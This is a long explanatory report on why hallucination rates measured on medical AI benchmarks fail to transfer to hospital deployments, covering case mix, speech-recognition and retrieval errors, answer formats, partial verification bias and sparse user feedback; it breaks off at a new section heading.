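Some benchmark developers have tried to bring their tests closer to practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the 5,000 realistic medical scenarios in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which covers 26 specialties and 49 languages. Its successor, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), uses three kinds of tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work: care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians wrote and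 revised the scoring criteria for each one.

This is a big improvement on examination questions, but the cases still come from clinicians who use one company's chatbot. A ward that wants a product to draft discharge summaries has a different mix of cases. Answers are scored from 0 to 100 and can lose points for leaving something out, so the score is also not a hallucination rate. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product used to create the conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from how OpenAI built the benchmark.

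Other new benchmarks cover hospital work outside the consultation, but with an artificial mix of cases. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), CHI-Bench has 75 cases from American healthcare administration, with 25 each on requests for an insurer's approval, insurers' reviews of care, and care management. An even split is sensible for comparing the three tasks, but few organizations will have a workload divided that way.

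The most direct answer to the problem of case mix is to measure errors on live traffic. OpenAI did this for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these rates:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
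| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

These rates come much closer to deployment than the others in this section, although the models are now old. But they are averages over all ChatGPT users' questions, with web browsing turned on. Medical questions may be a small part of the traffic, so the error rate on them could be several times higher with little effect on the average.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to predict how often the model would misbehave. It cautioned that the results did not directly measure safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ. A hallucination rate measured on another hospital's live traffic would need the same caution.

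### Do rankings hold when levels do not?

A hospital that is choosing between products may only need to know which one makes fewer errors. Benchmarks are often better at this than at predicting a rate. OpenAI scored five of its models on four versions of HealthBench, including HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians had agreed on:

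| Model | Professional | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 |

GPT-6 Astra's score ranges from 36.6 to 95.5 across the four versions of HealthBench, so no single score represents its overall performance. The ranking of the models is much more stable. Astra is first on three versions, and on the fourth all five models are within half a point. The main exception is GPT-5.5, which is last on two versions but ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the original HealthBench.

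These scores penalize long answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the scoring criteria. Without this penalty, GPT-5.6 Terra would lead on the original HealthBench with 58.7, and Astra would be third with 56.9. Here the scoring rule affects the ranking more than the choice of cases does. All five models come from one company, and models from different companies may differ more in their strengths.

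A ranking is safe from changes in case mix when one model has a lower error rate on every type of case. Otherwise it can reverse. Suppose the hospital in the example above considers a rival product with rates of 1% on routine cases, 4% on complex cases and 10% on poorly documented ones:

| | First product | Rival product |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark mix (80/15/5) | 1.75% | 1.9% |
| Hospital mix (40/40/20) | 4.8% | 4.0% |

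The first product scores better on the benchmark because it is better on routine cases, which make up most of the set. The rival is better for any hospital with more than one poorly documented case for every ten routine ones. A hospital could not tell this from the benchmark's overall rates alone.

One model can make fewer errors than another on every set of prompts, but by a margin that varies between sets. In OpenAI's August card, GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the high-stakes prompts, but about 30% fewer on the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three.

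A test set made from one model's past failures biases rankings against that model. Suppose two models each hallucinate on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. The second model will look far better on the prompts that the first one failed, although the two are equally good. A new model may therefore have an unfair advantage on conversations in which users flagged errors by its predecessors. This would exaggerate an improvement, though not necessarily create one where none existed.

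Rankings can also depend on which errors count, as the previous section showed for prescriptions. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied tools that check academic references for errors. Their benchmark includes 14 types of faulty reference, in roughly equal numbers to measure each type well. When they changed how they scored references to real works with some details wrong, a different tool came first. Because they labelled every reference by type, a user who defines errors differently can calculate a new ranking from the same results.

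### Reweighting to the local mix, and when it fails

If a benchmark publishes a separate rate for each type of case, a hospital can estimate its own rate by putting its share of each type into the formula. Epidemiologists adjust for age in much the same way when they compare death rates in two towns. For a hospital with 40% routine, 40% complex and 20% poorly documented cases, the estimate would be 4.8%, compared with the benchmark's 1.75%. The hospital could calculate this without checking any new notes for hallucinations, but it would have to sort a sample of its cases into the three types, using the benchmark's definitions.

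Reweighting depends heavily on case types that the benchmark may have barely sampled. In a benchmark of 2,000 cases, only 100 would be poorly documented. If 15 of those had hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate in this group would run from about 9% to 23%. Because of this uncertainty alone, the hospital's overall rate could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.5%. Dividing cases into more types makes each group smaller. A statistical model that estimates the effects of several features at once, such as the length of the record and the number of medicines, can help. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that Mulherin and Miller recommended one such model, logistic regression, for diagnostic tests in small groups of patients.

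More data will not help if the benchmark lacks a type of case altogether. Suppose the benchmark has no consultations with an interpreter, but 10% of the hospital's consultations involve one, and the other 90% have the mix above. Those 90% contribute 4.3 percentage points to the overall rate. If the rate with an interpreter is 5%, the overall rate is 4.8%, but if it is 30%, the overall rate is 7.3%. The benchmark cannot show which is closer, so the hospital would have to check some interpreted consultations itself.

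Reweighting also fails when cases of the same type differ between the benchmark and the hospital. A "complex" case might be a patient with four medicines in the benchmark and eleven in the hospital. If the hospital's rate for complex cases is 8% instead of 4%, its overall rate is 6.4%, even if the hospital has counted its cases correctly. Contamination has a similar effect, since a question that appeared in the model's training data and a new one can belong to the same type but have very different error rates.

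The doctor with the infection test made this mistake. The 78% figure was already reweighted, because it combined the test's published sensitivity and specificity with the correct local prevalence of 10%. It was still far above 50% because infected patients were easier to recognize in the hospital study than in a family practice, and uninfected patients were easier to rule out. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn that such calculations only partly adjust for differences between populations, and advise researchers to evaluate a test on the people who will receive it.

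## Is the product in use the system that was tested?

Reweighting adjusts a benchmark's rate to a hospital's mix of cases, but it assumes that the hospital uses the system the researchers tested, and hospitals usually don't. A benchmark tests a language model on clean text with a fixed prompt, whereas a hospital buys a product in which the model is only one component. An ambient scribe, which drafts a visit note from a recorded consultation, also needs a speech recognizer and the vendor's instructions. A product that answers questions about a patient has to search the record first. Each component can add errors, and some can also remove them.

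### From the consultation to the screen

| Stage | Errors it can add | Would a test on clean text catch them? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Wrong drug, number or side of the body; a lost "not" | No |
| Speaker labels | A clinician's question recorded as the patient's statement | No |
| Record search | Missing or outdated documents | Not if the test supplies the right documents |
| Vendor's prompt and settings | More invented details, or fewer | Only if the test uses the same ones |
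| Language model | False or unsupported statements | Yes |
| Interface | Advice squeezed into a fixed category | Only if the test uses the same format |
| User | Symptoms left out; correct advice ignored | No |

Some speech recognition errors are easy to spot. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example "the upper left K9 is measly angulated". It also reports that a recognizer turned "upper right canine" into "upper left canine", which is harder to notice because it reads normally. If a language model copies the wrong side into the note, the note matches the transcript but is wrong about the patient, and a benchmark that starts from the transcript would count it as correct.

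Scribe software can also transcribe the words correctly but attribute them to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, describes how a clinician's question can end up in the transcript as something the patient said.

An AI scribe that produces a better transcript does not always produce a better note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care. One had an excellent transcript but a good note, while two had good transcripts and excellent notes. All six products omitted some information.

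### The nursing dictation study

In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the speech recognizer but kept the same language model. Nurses at a hospital in Taiwan dictate in Mandarin mixed with English medical terms. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, transcribes the recording, and GPT-4o arranges the text into a note with fields for data, action, response and teaching.

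The team gave GPT-4o three transcripts of each of 327 recordings from routine care: one by a human, one by Whisper after extra training on nurses' speech (fine-tuning), and one by Whisper without that training. They counted anything in GPT-4o's notes that the human transcript did not support as a hallucination.

| Transcript given to GPT-4o | Transcription error rate | Notes with a hallucination (95% confidence interval) | Average hallucinated share of a note |
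|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Reference | 28, or 8.56% (5.99–12.10) | 2.35% |
| Fine-tuned Whisper | 6.67% | 26, or 7.95% (5.48–11.40) | 2.51% |
| Untuned Whisper | 44.79% | 65, or 20% (16.01–24.69) | 8.98% |

A benchmark using human transcripts would have given 8.56% whichever speech recognizer the hospital installed. That would have been a good forecast for the fine-tuned version, whose result differed by two notes, which could easily be chance. It would have been too low by more than half for the untuned version.

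The 2.51% hallucination rate in the abstract is the average share of a note's content that was hallucinated, not the share of notes that contained a hallucination. By August 2025, nurses were using the system for 65,417 notes a month. If 7.95% of drafts contained a hallucination, about 5,200 drafts a month would have had one before the nurses reviewed them.

All of these rates were scored automatically by GPT-4o, which had also written the notes. It split each note into claims and checked them against the human transcript. Senior nurses looked at drafts informally, but Su and colleagues list the lack of a formal human check as a limitation. The score also ignored omissions, which may partly explain why only a fifth of notes had a hallucination even though the untuned recognizer got so much of the speech wrong. GPT-4o may also have corrected some errors from context when it wrote the notes,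 or missed some when it checked them. The comparison between recognizers is therefore more convincing than any of the three rates on its own.

### Noise and interpreters

Vendors often describe a speech recognizer by its word error rate, in which a missed "um" counts as much as a missed "not". In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They added background noise to 272 recordings of simulated consultations, transcribed the clean and noisy versions with Whisper, and gave both sets of transcripts to the same language model with the same settings.

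Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the number of consultations with an unsafe output doubled from 37 to 74. In one example, a patient could climb three or four "flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but the noisy transcript had "steps" instead. When other people talked loudly in the background, 91.54% of outputs were unsafe. "Unsafe" includes dangerous omissions, and another language model classified the outputs, so these are not hallucination rates. But the same model classified the clean and noisy versions, so lenient or strict marking alone can't easily explain the doubling.

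Interpreters can introduce errors before the speech recognizer does. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, recorded five scripted encounters in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes, and played them to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient were much more likely to reach the notes (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician (3 and 2 out of 10).

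In one scenario, the interpreter left out a child's wheezing. One scribe also left it out, but the other included it, apparently from the original Spanish. A test that supplied only the interpreter's English would not have shown this advantage and would have counted the first scribe's note as accurate.

### What the search does not find

Many products search for relevant documents and give them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to contrast dye, and the only mention is in one of 800 old notes. If the search finds such notes 90% of the time and the model otherwise answers "no reaction recorded", the answer will be wrong for one in ten patients who had a reaction. A benchmark that gives the model the right note would record none of these errors, and neither would a checker that compared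 the answer only with the documents the search had found.

The documents can also be out of date. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* describes a chatbot for cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, that drew on a 2020 Japanese guideline. Its answers were better than the cardiologists', but some of its statements about newer therapies were inaccurate. The paper cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% from an earlier study rather than measuring the chatbot's own. Asgari and colleagues reported the same figure for GPT-4's visit notes, and it is very weak evidence of how often a Japanese chatbot hallucinates when answering questions from a guideline.

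Citations make checking easier, but a citation may not support the sentence it follows. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) tested five models on 1,200 medical questions. Even for GPT-4 with web search, the best of the five, about 30% of statements had no support in the sources it gave. Support also varied with the type of question, and only 30% of its answers to questions based on a Reddit forum were fully supported. These models are now old, but a hospital can run the same check on a current product.

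### Prompts and answer formats

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product soon after its January 2026 launch. It reported that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The prompts required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not allow it to ask clarifying questions.

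In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the answer format contributed to measured triage failures. In one experiment, they described the same asthma emergency 25 times to each of five models. GPT-5.2 chose the correct lettered option 4 times, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. With the same change in format, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct answers to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

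Their second experiment used the 60 original cases and six models, and here free text did slightly worse, with 78.7% of answers in the acceptable range compared with 81.8% for the original prompt. The 52% figure came from only four of these cases, each in 16 variations. On the basic versions of those four, the share of answers that were not urgent enough was:

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Not urgent enough |
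|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter | 21% |

All the free-text failures recommended same-day care, which the scorers counted as C (within 24 to 48 hours) and not D. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a certain sign was present, which is reasonable advice in a conversation but hard to score as a single letter. Because the format can raise or lower the rate, a hospital cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

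Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. Their results are good evidence that the format matters, but they don't give an error rate for ChatGPT Health.

Researchers sometimes switch off part of a product on purpose. *From risk classification to clinical action*, which in August 2026 tested public chatbots on preventing diabetic foot ulcers, left web search off so that every model worked from the same information. This makes the comparison fairer, but a nurse who leaves search on is using a different system from the one tested.

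### Chatbots in the hands of the public

The largest gap between how models perform alone and how they perform in use comes from a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each participant up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what kind of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often the participants and the models alone named at least one relevant condition.

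| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

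The first drop in the table occurred largely because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The second drop was larger. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were not much better at picking the right ones.

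This is a failure rate for a person and a model together, not a 65% hallucination rate. Suppose someone with bleeding around the brain mentions a headache but not that it came on suddenly. A chatbot that suggests migraine may have said nothing false, yet the person ends up with the wrong answer. Someone can also ignore a correct suggestion. The models also made factual errors, such as recommending an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, but the main results don't count these separately.

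Standard tests would not have predicted the problem. When the researchers replaced participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Helen Salisbury, a doctor who writes for the BMJ, compared the result to drugs that work in a test tube but not in humans (Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*). In diagnostic terms, the test being applied differs from the one that was studied. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks begin after someone has turned a patient's vague worry into a clear clinical problem.

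The study's participants used the models between August and October 2024, so those models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better.

### When the product does better than the model

A later study with real patients suggests that product design can recover some of the first drop. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker, all built on Google's Gemini. One version was close to the bare model, instructed only to stick to health topics. The other four gathered more information, mostly by asking questions, before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. These four were 28% more accurate on average. A list counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported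 receiving from a clinician.

A benchmark of the bare model would therefore have underestimated the better products. But the base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was only slightly newer than the models in the UK study. The researchers also scored the chatbot's list rather than what users concluded from it, so the second, larger drop could still occur.

Vendor safeguards can reduce false statements. Jiang and colleagues added a step in which the model had to quote the transcript for each safety-related entry, and a program deleted any quotation that did not match word for word. If no valid quotation was left, the program emptied the field. With the loudest background speech, this cut unsafe outputs from 91.5% to 71.0%. This step cannot correct speech that the recognizer transcribed wrongly, because the wrong words are in the transcript, and emptying fields may cause omissions.

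Retrieval with citations can also save time without an obvious loss of quality. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested a tool at Duke Health that searches a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Twenty clinical staff finished tasks 37.6% faster with it than with the record system alone, and their work was about as accurate and complete. The trial did not test a model on its own, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed.

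### Repeated runs and silent updates

A language model can give different text for the same input because it usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Jiang and colleagues set it to zero to keep this variation out of their comparison, while the Taiwanese nursing system ran at 0.7. A hallucination rate measured at zero may not hold for a product running at 0.7, even with the same model and prompt.

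In the asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 identical runs, so a benchmark that ran the case once would have had about a one-in-six chance of recording a success. Small changes in wording add to this variation. In the UK study, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

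One run per case can still give a fair estimate of the average rate, but it doesn't show whether a model would fail on the same cases each time. Suppose two models each hallucinate on 4% of outputs. The first always fails on the same 4 cases out of 100, while the second has a 4% chance of failing on any case. After three runs of all 100 cases, the first model has still failed on only 4 of them, while the second has failed at least once on about 12 (1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%). A hospital might learn which cases are difficult for the first model and avoid using it for them. The second model has no such cases, and a vendor that tries to reproduce a reported error will usually get a note without the error.

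Repeated runs on the same cases also add less evidence than an equal number of new cases would. Running the first model 20 times on those 100 cases would produce 2,000 outputs, but no more information about its error rate on new patients than running it once on each case.

Products also change after a study ends, or even during it. Rabotin and colleagues tested their two scribes in August 2025 and published the results in July 2026, warning that frequent, unannounced updates limit the reproducibility of those results. The nursing system's developers kept adjusting it in response to feedback while its use doubled. The share of its notes with a hallucination fell from 20% to 7.95%, with GPT-4o in place throughout. A hospital that tracks only the name of the language model could miss such a change, and could also miss a faulty update to the recognizer that raised the rate again. The hospital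 would need the version of every component, and notice of each change, to know when to test again.

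## What goes wrong when only some outputs are checked?

A hospital can avoid the problems of case mix and product differences by measuring hallucinations in the product it uses, on its own patients. But comparing a summary with the whole chart takes a clinician a long time, so most hospitals check only a fraction of the outputs. The measured rate then depends on which ones they check.

### Hotspots and missed disease

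Diagnostic researchers have the same problem, which they call partial verification, when some of the people who take a test never receive the reference standard. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans for patients with cancer of the oesophagus. Before surgery meant to cure the cancer, doctors use the scan to look for metastases (tumours that have spread elsewhere), which appear as hotspots. Doctors can biopsy a hotspot, but if the scan shows none, they don't know where to take a biopsy. Researchers can therefore learn how many hotspots are cancer, but not how many metastases the scan missed. Every metastasis that a biopsy confirms was visible on the scan, so the scan's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

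Sometimes the reference standard is too dangerous to use on everyone. Angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels, is still the best way to detect a clot in the lungs, but doctors consider it unethical for patients who are unlikely to have a clot. Patients can also drop out. In a study of prostate cancer screening, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for an ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of those men never had them, for unknown reasons.

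When the test result alone determines who gets the reference standard, partial verification biases sensitivity and specificity but not the positive predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of hotspots that are cancer, which does not depend on the patients without hotspots.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a method for correcting accuracy estimates when only some people are checked. It assumes that among people with the same test result, those who were not checked resemble those who were. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them went on to have angiography, the reference standard.

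| | Disease found | No disease found | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Scan negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Doctors checked 30% of the patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one. Of the 200 patients with confirmed disease, 195 had a positive scan, so the uncorrected sensitivity is 97.5%. The correction takes four steps:

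1. Among the checked patients with a positive scan, 195 of 427 had the disease, or 45.7%.
2. If the same share applies to all 1,423 patients with a positive scan, about 650 of them had the disease.
3. Among the checked patients with a negative scan, 5 of 44 had the disease, or 11.4%. Applied to all 1,265 patients with a negative scan, this gives about 144 more.
4. The total is about 794 patients with the disease, of whom 650 had a positive scan. The corrected sensitivity is 650/794, or 81.9%.

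The same steps raise the specificity from 14.4% to 59.2% and lower the estimated prevalence from 42.5% (200 of 471) to 29.5% (794 of 2,688). Prevalence is a by-product for researchers studying a heart scan, but correcting it is the most useful part for a hospital, because a hallucination rate is a prevalence.

The estimate of 144 missed cases is based on five people. If doctors had found four or six instead, the corrected sensitivity would have been 85% or 79%. The uncorrected sensitivity is further from the truth but looks more precise, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 95% to almost 100%, while the corrected one runs from 68% to 93%.

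The correction works only if, among patients with the same test result, who gets checked is random. Researchers can relax this condition a little by also using other facts they have recorded. When Arifin and Yusof took account of whether patients were over 60, the corrected sensitivity rose to 84.0%. But a cardiologist may send a patient for angiography because the patient looks grey and short of breath, and may not have written that down. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test for this with the data they have, because the data do not include the information they would need.

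### Ten thousand summaries

The hypothetical hospital with an error rate of 4.8% has produced 10,000 summaries, of which 480 contain an error. A checker, such as a second language model, flags 1,000 of them. Physicians then compare summaries with the whole chart, and we assume for now that they make no mistakes.

| | Contains an error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
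| Unflagged | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 480 | 9,520 | 10,000 |

If the physicians read only the flagged summaries, they find 300 errors. The hospital may report an error rate of 3% (300 of 10,000) and believe that its checker has a sensitivity of 100%, because every known error was flagged. The true error rate is 4.8% (480 of 10,000), and the true sensitivity is 62.5% (300 of 480). The hospital has correctly measured only the positive predictive value, which is 30% because 30% of flags are right.

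To estimate how many other errors there are, physicians have to read some of the unflagged summaries. Suppose they read 900 of the 9,000, chosen at random. At an error rate of 2%, they should find about 18 errors. The sample is a tenth of the unflagged summaries, so 18 errors in it suggest about 180 in all 9,000. Adding the 300 errors already found gives an estimated total of 480.

This calculation is an example of inverse-probability weighting, in which each checked case counts as one divided by its chance of being checked. Flagged summaries had a 100% chance and count once, and unflagged summaries had a 10% chance and count ten times. With only these two groups, this gives the same result as the Begg and Greenes method. Weighting is more convenient when the chances vary in other ways, for example if the hospital checks 30% of unflagged summaries from intensive care and 5% of the rest. It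 cannot help with cases that had no chance of being checked, such as the patients without hotspots, because there are no results from them to weight.

The number of errors the physicians find will vary from sample to sample, so it won't always be 18. This affects only the estimate for the unflagged summaries, because the physicians read all the flagged ones and counted 300 errors there. The standard error of a 2% rate in a sample of 900 is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 900), or about 0.47 percentage points, which is about 42 errors over 9,000 summaries. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the estimated total is 480 plus or minus about 82 errors, or a rate of 4.0% to 5.6%. The interval for the checker's sensitivity is wider, from about 53% to 75%.

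Physicians read 1,900 summaries instead of 10,000 to get this result. Dividing their time differently between flagged and unflagged summaries might narrow the interval without adding work.

### When the sample is not random

A study of cervical screening in Zimbabwe shows the risk of checking only 10% of the negatives and weighting them to represent the rest. The screening test was visual inspection, in which a health worker applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix and looks for areas that turn white. The reference standard was colposcopy, an examination under magnification. In the first phase, only 10% of the women who tested negative had colposcopy, while in the second phase nearly all the women did.

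| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, uncorrected | 66% | 34% |
| First phase, corrected | 20% | 80% |
| Second phase | 77% | 64% |

The corrected figures for the first phase, a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 80%, made the test look useless, because a woman would have a one-in-five chance of testing positive whether or not she had the disease. If the second phase is a fair guide, the correction moved the sensitivity estimate much further from the true value.

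The researchers found that the study had needed more colposcopies than the country could provide, and that the selection of women with negative tests had stopped being random. The uncorrected figures imply that disease was about as common among the checked women who had tested negative as among those who had tested positive. One would expect this if busy staff did not follow the random list and instead sent the women they were worried about for colposcopy, each of whom then counted roughly ten times.

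The hospital could easily make the same mistake. If physicians replace some of the 900 random summaries with ones that look suspicious, and 6% of those they read contain an error, they will find 54 errors. The weighted count is then 540, and the estimated rate is 8.4%. If they instead skip the long charts at the end of a shift and find only 9 errors, the estimate is 3.9%.

A hospital that suspects this problem can estimate its possible effect. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that uses the ratio between the chance of checking an item with the condition and the chance of checking one without it. This ratio is unknown, so the researcher tries a range of values. Suppose again that the physicians find 18 errors among 900 unflagged summaries. If summaries with an error were three times as likely to be read as those without one, the 9,000 contain only about 61 errors and the overall rate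 is 3.6%. If they were a third as likely to be read, the 9,000 contain about 519 errors and the rate is 8.2%. Chance alone gave a range of 4.0% to 5.6%, so moderately selective checking can affect the estimate more than the size of the sample does.

It is easier to prevent the problem. A computer can draw the list, and the hospital can record which summaries on it nobody read.

Random selection alone was not enough in Zimbabwe, however. Simulations with a disease prevalence of 9% showed that the study needed to check more than half of the women with negative tests for the confidence interval to have a better than 90% chance of containing the true sensitivity. The fraction needed depends on the prevalence and the total number of people. Checking 10% of the hospital's unflagged summaries is adequate for estimating its overall rate because that is 900 summaries, but a small clinic would learn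 very little from checking 10% of its own.

The flagged and unflagged summaries also need the same reference standard. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of the elbow extension test, which doctors hoped to use to rule out fractures. Patients who tested positive had an X-ray, while most of those who tested negative got a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. But 181 patients with a negative test had an X-ray, against the protocol. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown for everyone, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. A telephone call will not find a small fracture that heals without treatment. A physician who reads flagged summaries against the whole chart might check unflagged ones only against the last progress note. If the quicker check finds only half of the errors in the unflagged summaries, the hospital's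 estimate falls from 4.8% to 3.9%.

### Who sends feedback

Few hospitals draw random samples. Most rely on users to report problems, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside each answer.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that searches patients' records, summarizes them and helps write notes at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. In a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, users rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of replies.

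Griot and colleagues think the pilot had more feedback because its participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study. They suggest that most users give no feedback because clinicians are busy, the system doesn't require a rating, and they have little reason to rate a reply that is good enough.

This fall in feedback could easily be mistaken for an improvement. Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of replies in the pilot (22 of 815) to 0.5% in routine use (100 of about 20,000), so a dashboard of complaints per reply would show a drop of more than 80%. But the share of ratings that were negative rose slightly, from 47% to 53%. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the assistant got better or worse.

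During the pilot, users selected "hallucination" as the reason for a rating only once. The assistant had written that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient, which was not in the record. The physician added that it was true, so the statement was unfaithful to the record but not false. One report is 0.12% of the replies or 2.1% of the ratings, and either figure would be hard to defend as a hallucination rate. The other ratings are no more reliable as labels. One physician gave a thumbs up while complaining that the assistant had not accurately reproduced an operation described in a letter. Nobody left feedback on note writing, the purpose of 15% of the conversations, so the ratings contain no information about errors in notes.

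Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a similar assistant at an academic medical centre, where users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions. Residents (physicians in training) used the assistant often but did not give feedback, while nurses gave feedback at a much higher rate than other users. A program for predicting which replies users would reject did better when its input included the user's role, their department and which model had answered than when it had only the question. So a thumbs down depends partly on who is reading. Unell and colleagues also stress that users may reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong style or doesn't suit their purpose.

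AI scribes get even less feedback. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, submitted in a scribe app over 16 months. The app drafted notes for 50,123 encounters, and physicians commented on 467 of them.

| Deployment | Outputs | With feedback | Share with feedback | Negative share of ratings |
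|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griot and colleagues, pilot | 815 replies | 47 | 5.8% | 47% |
| Griot and colleagues, routine use | About 20,000 replies | 190 | Under 1% | 53% |
| Unell and colleagues | 74,729 interactions | 1,196 | 1.6% | About 39% in the last 19 weeks |
| Dai and colleagues | 50,123 encounters | 467 | 0.93% | Comments only |

The comments in San Francisco came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician sent 151 of them, almost a third. Dai and colleagues set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication errors such as wrong doses. The second largest, with 67, was about sleep medicine and appears to come mostly from one sleep specialist. The scribe might be unusually bad at sleep medicine, or this specialist might be unusually conscientious about reporting. Dai and colleagues treat the comments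 as signs that problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are, since physicians may correct an error without telling anyone.

Reports are very useful for finding what kinds of errors occur. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers 107 free-text comments that users of another scribe sent in about three months, each linked to an investigation. Some comments led to software fixes, and others came from clinicians who had misunderstood how the software was meant to work. In one investigation, one patient's information had contaminated another's, and the cause was unclear. A single report of such an error is enough reason to act, whatever the error's rate.

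### Striking errors and plausible ones

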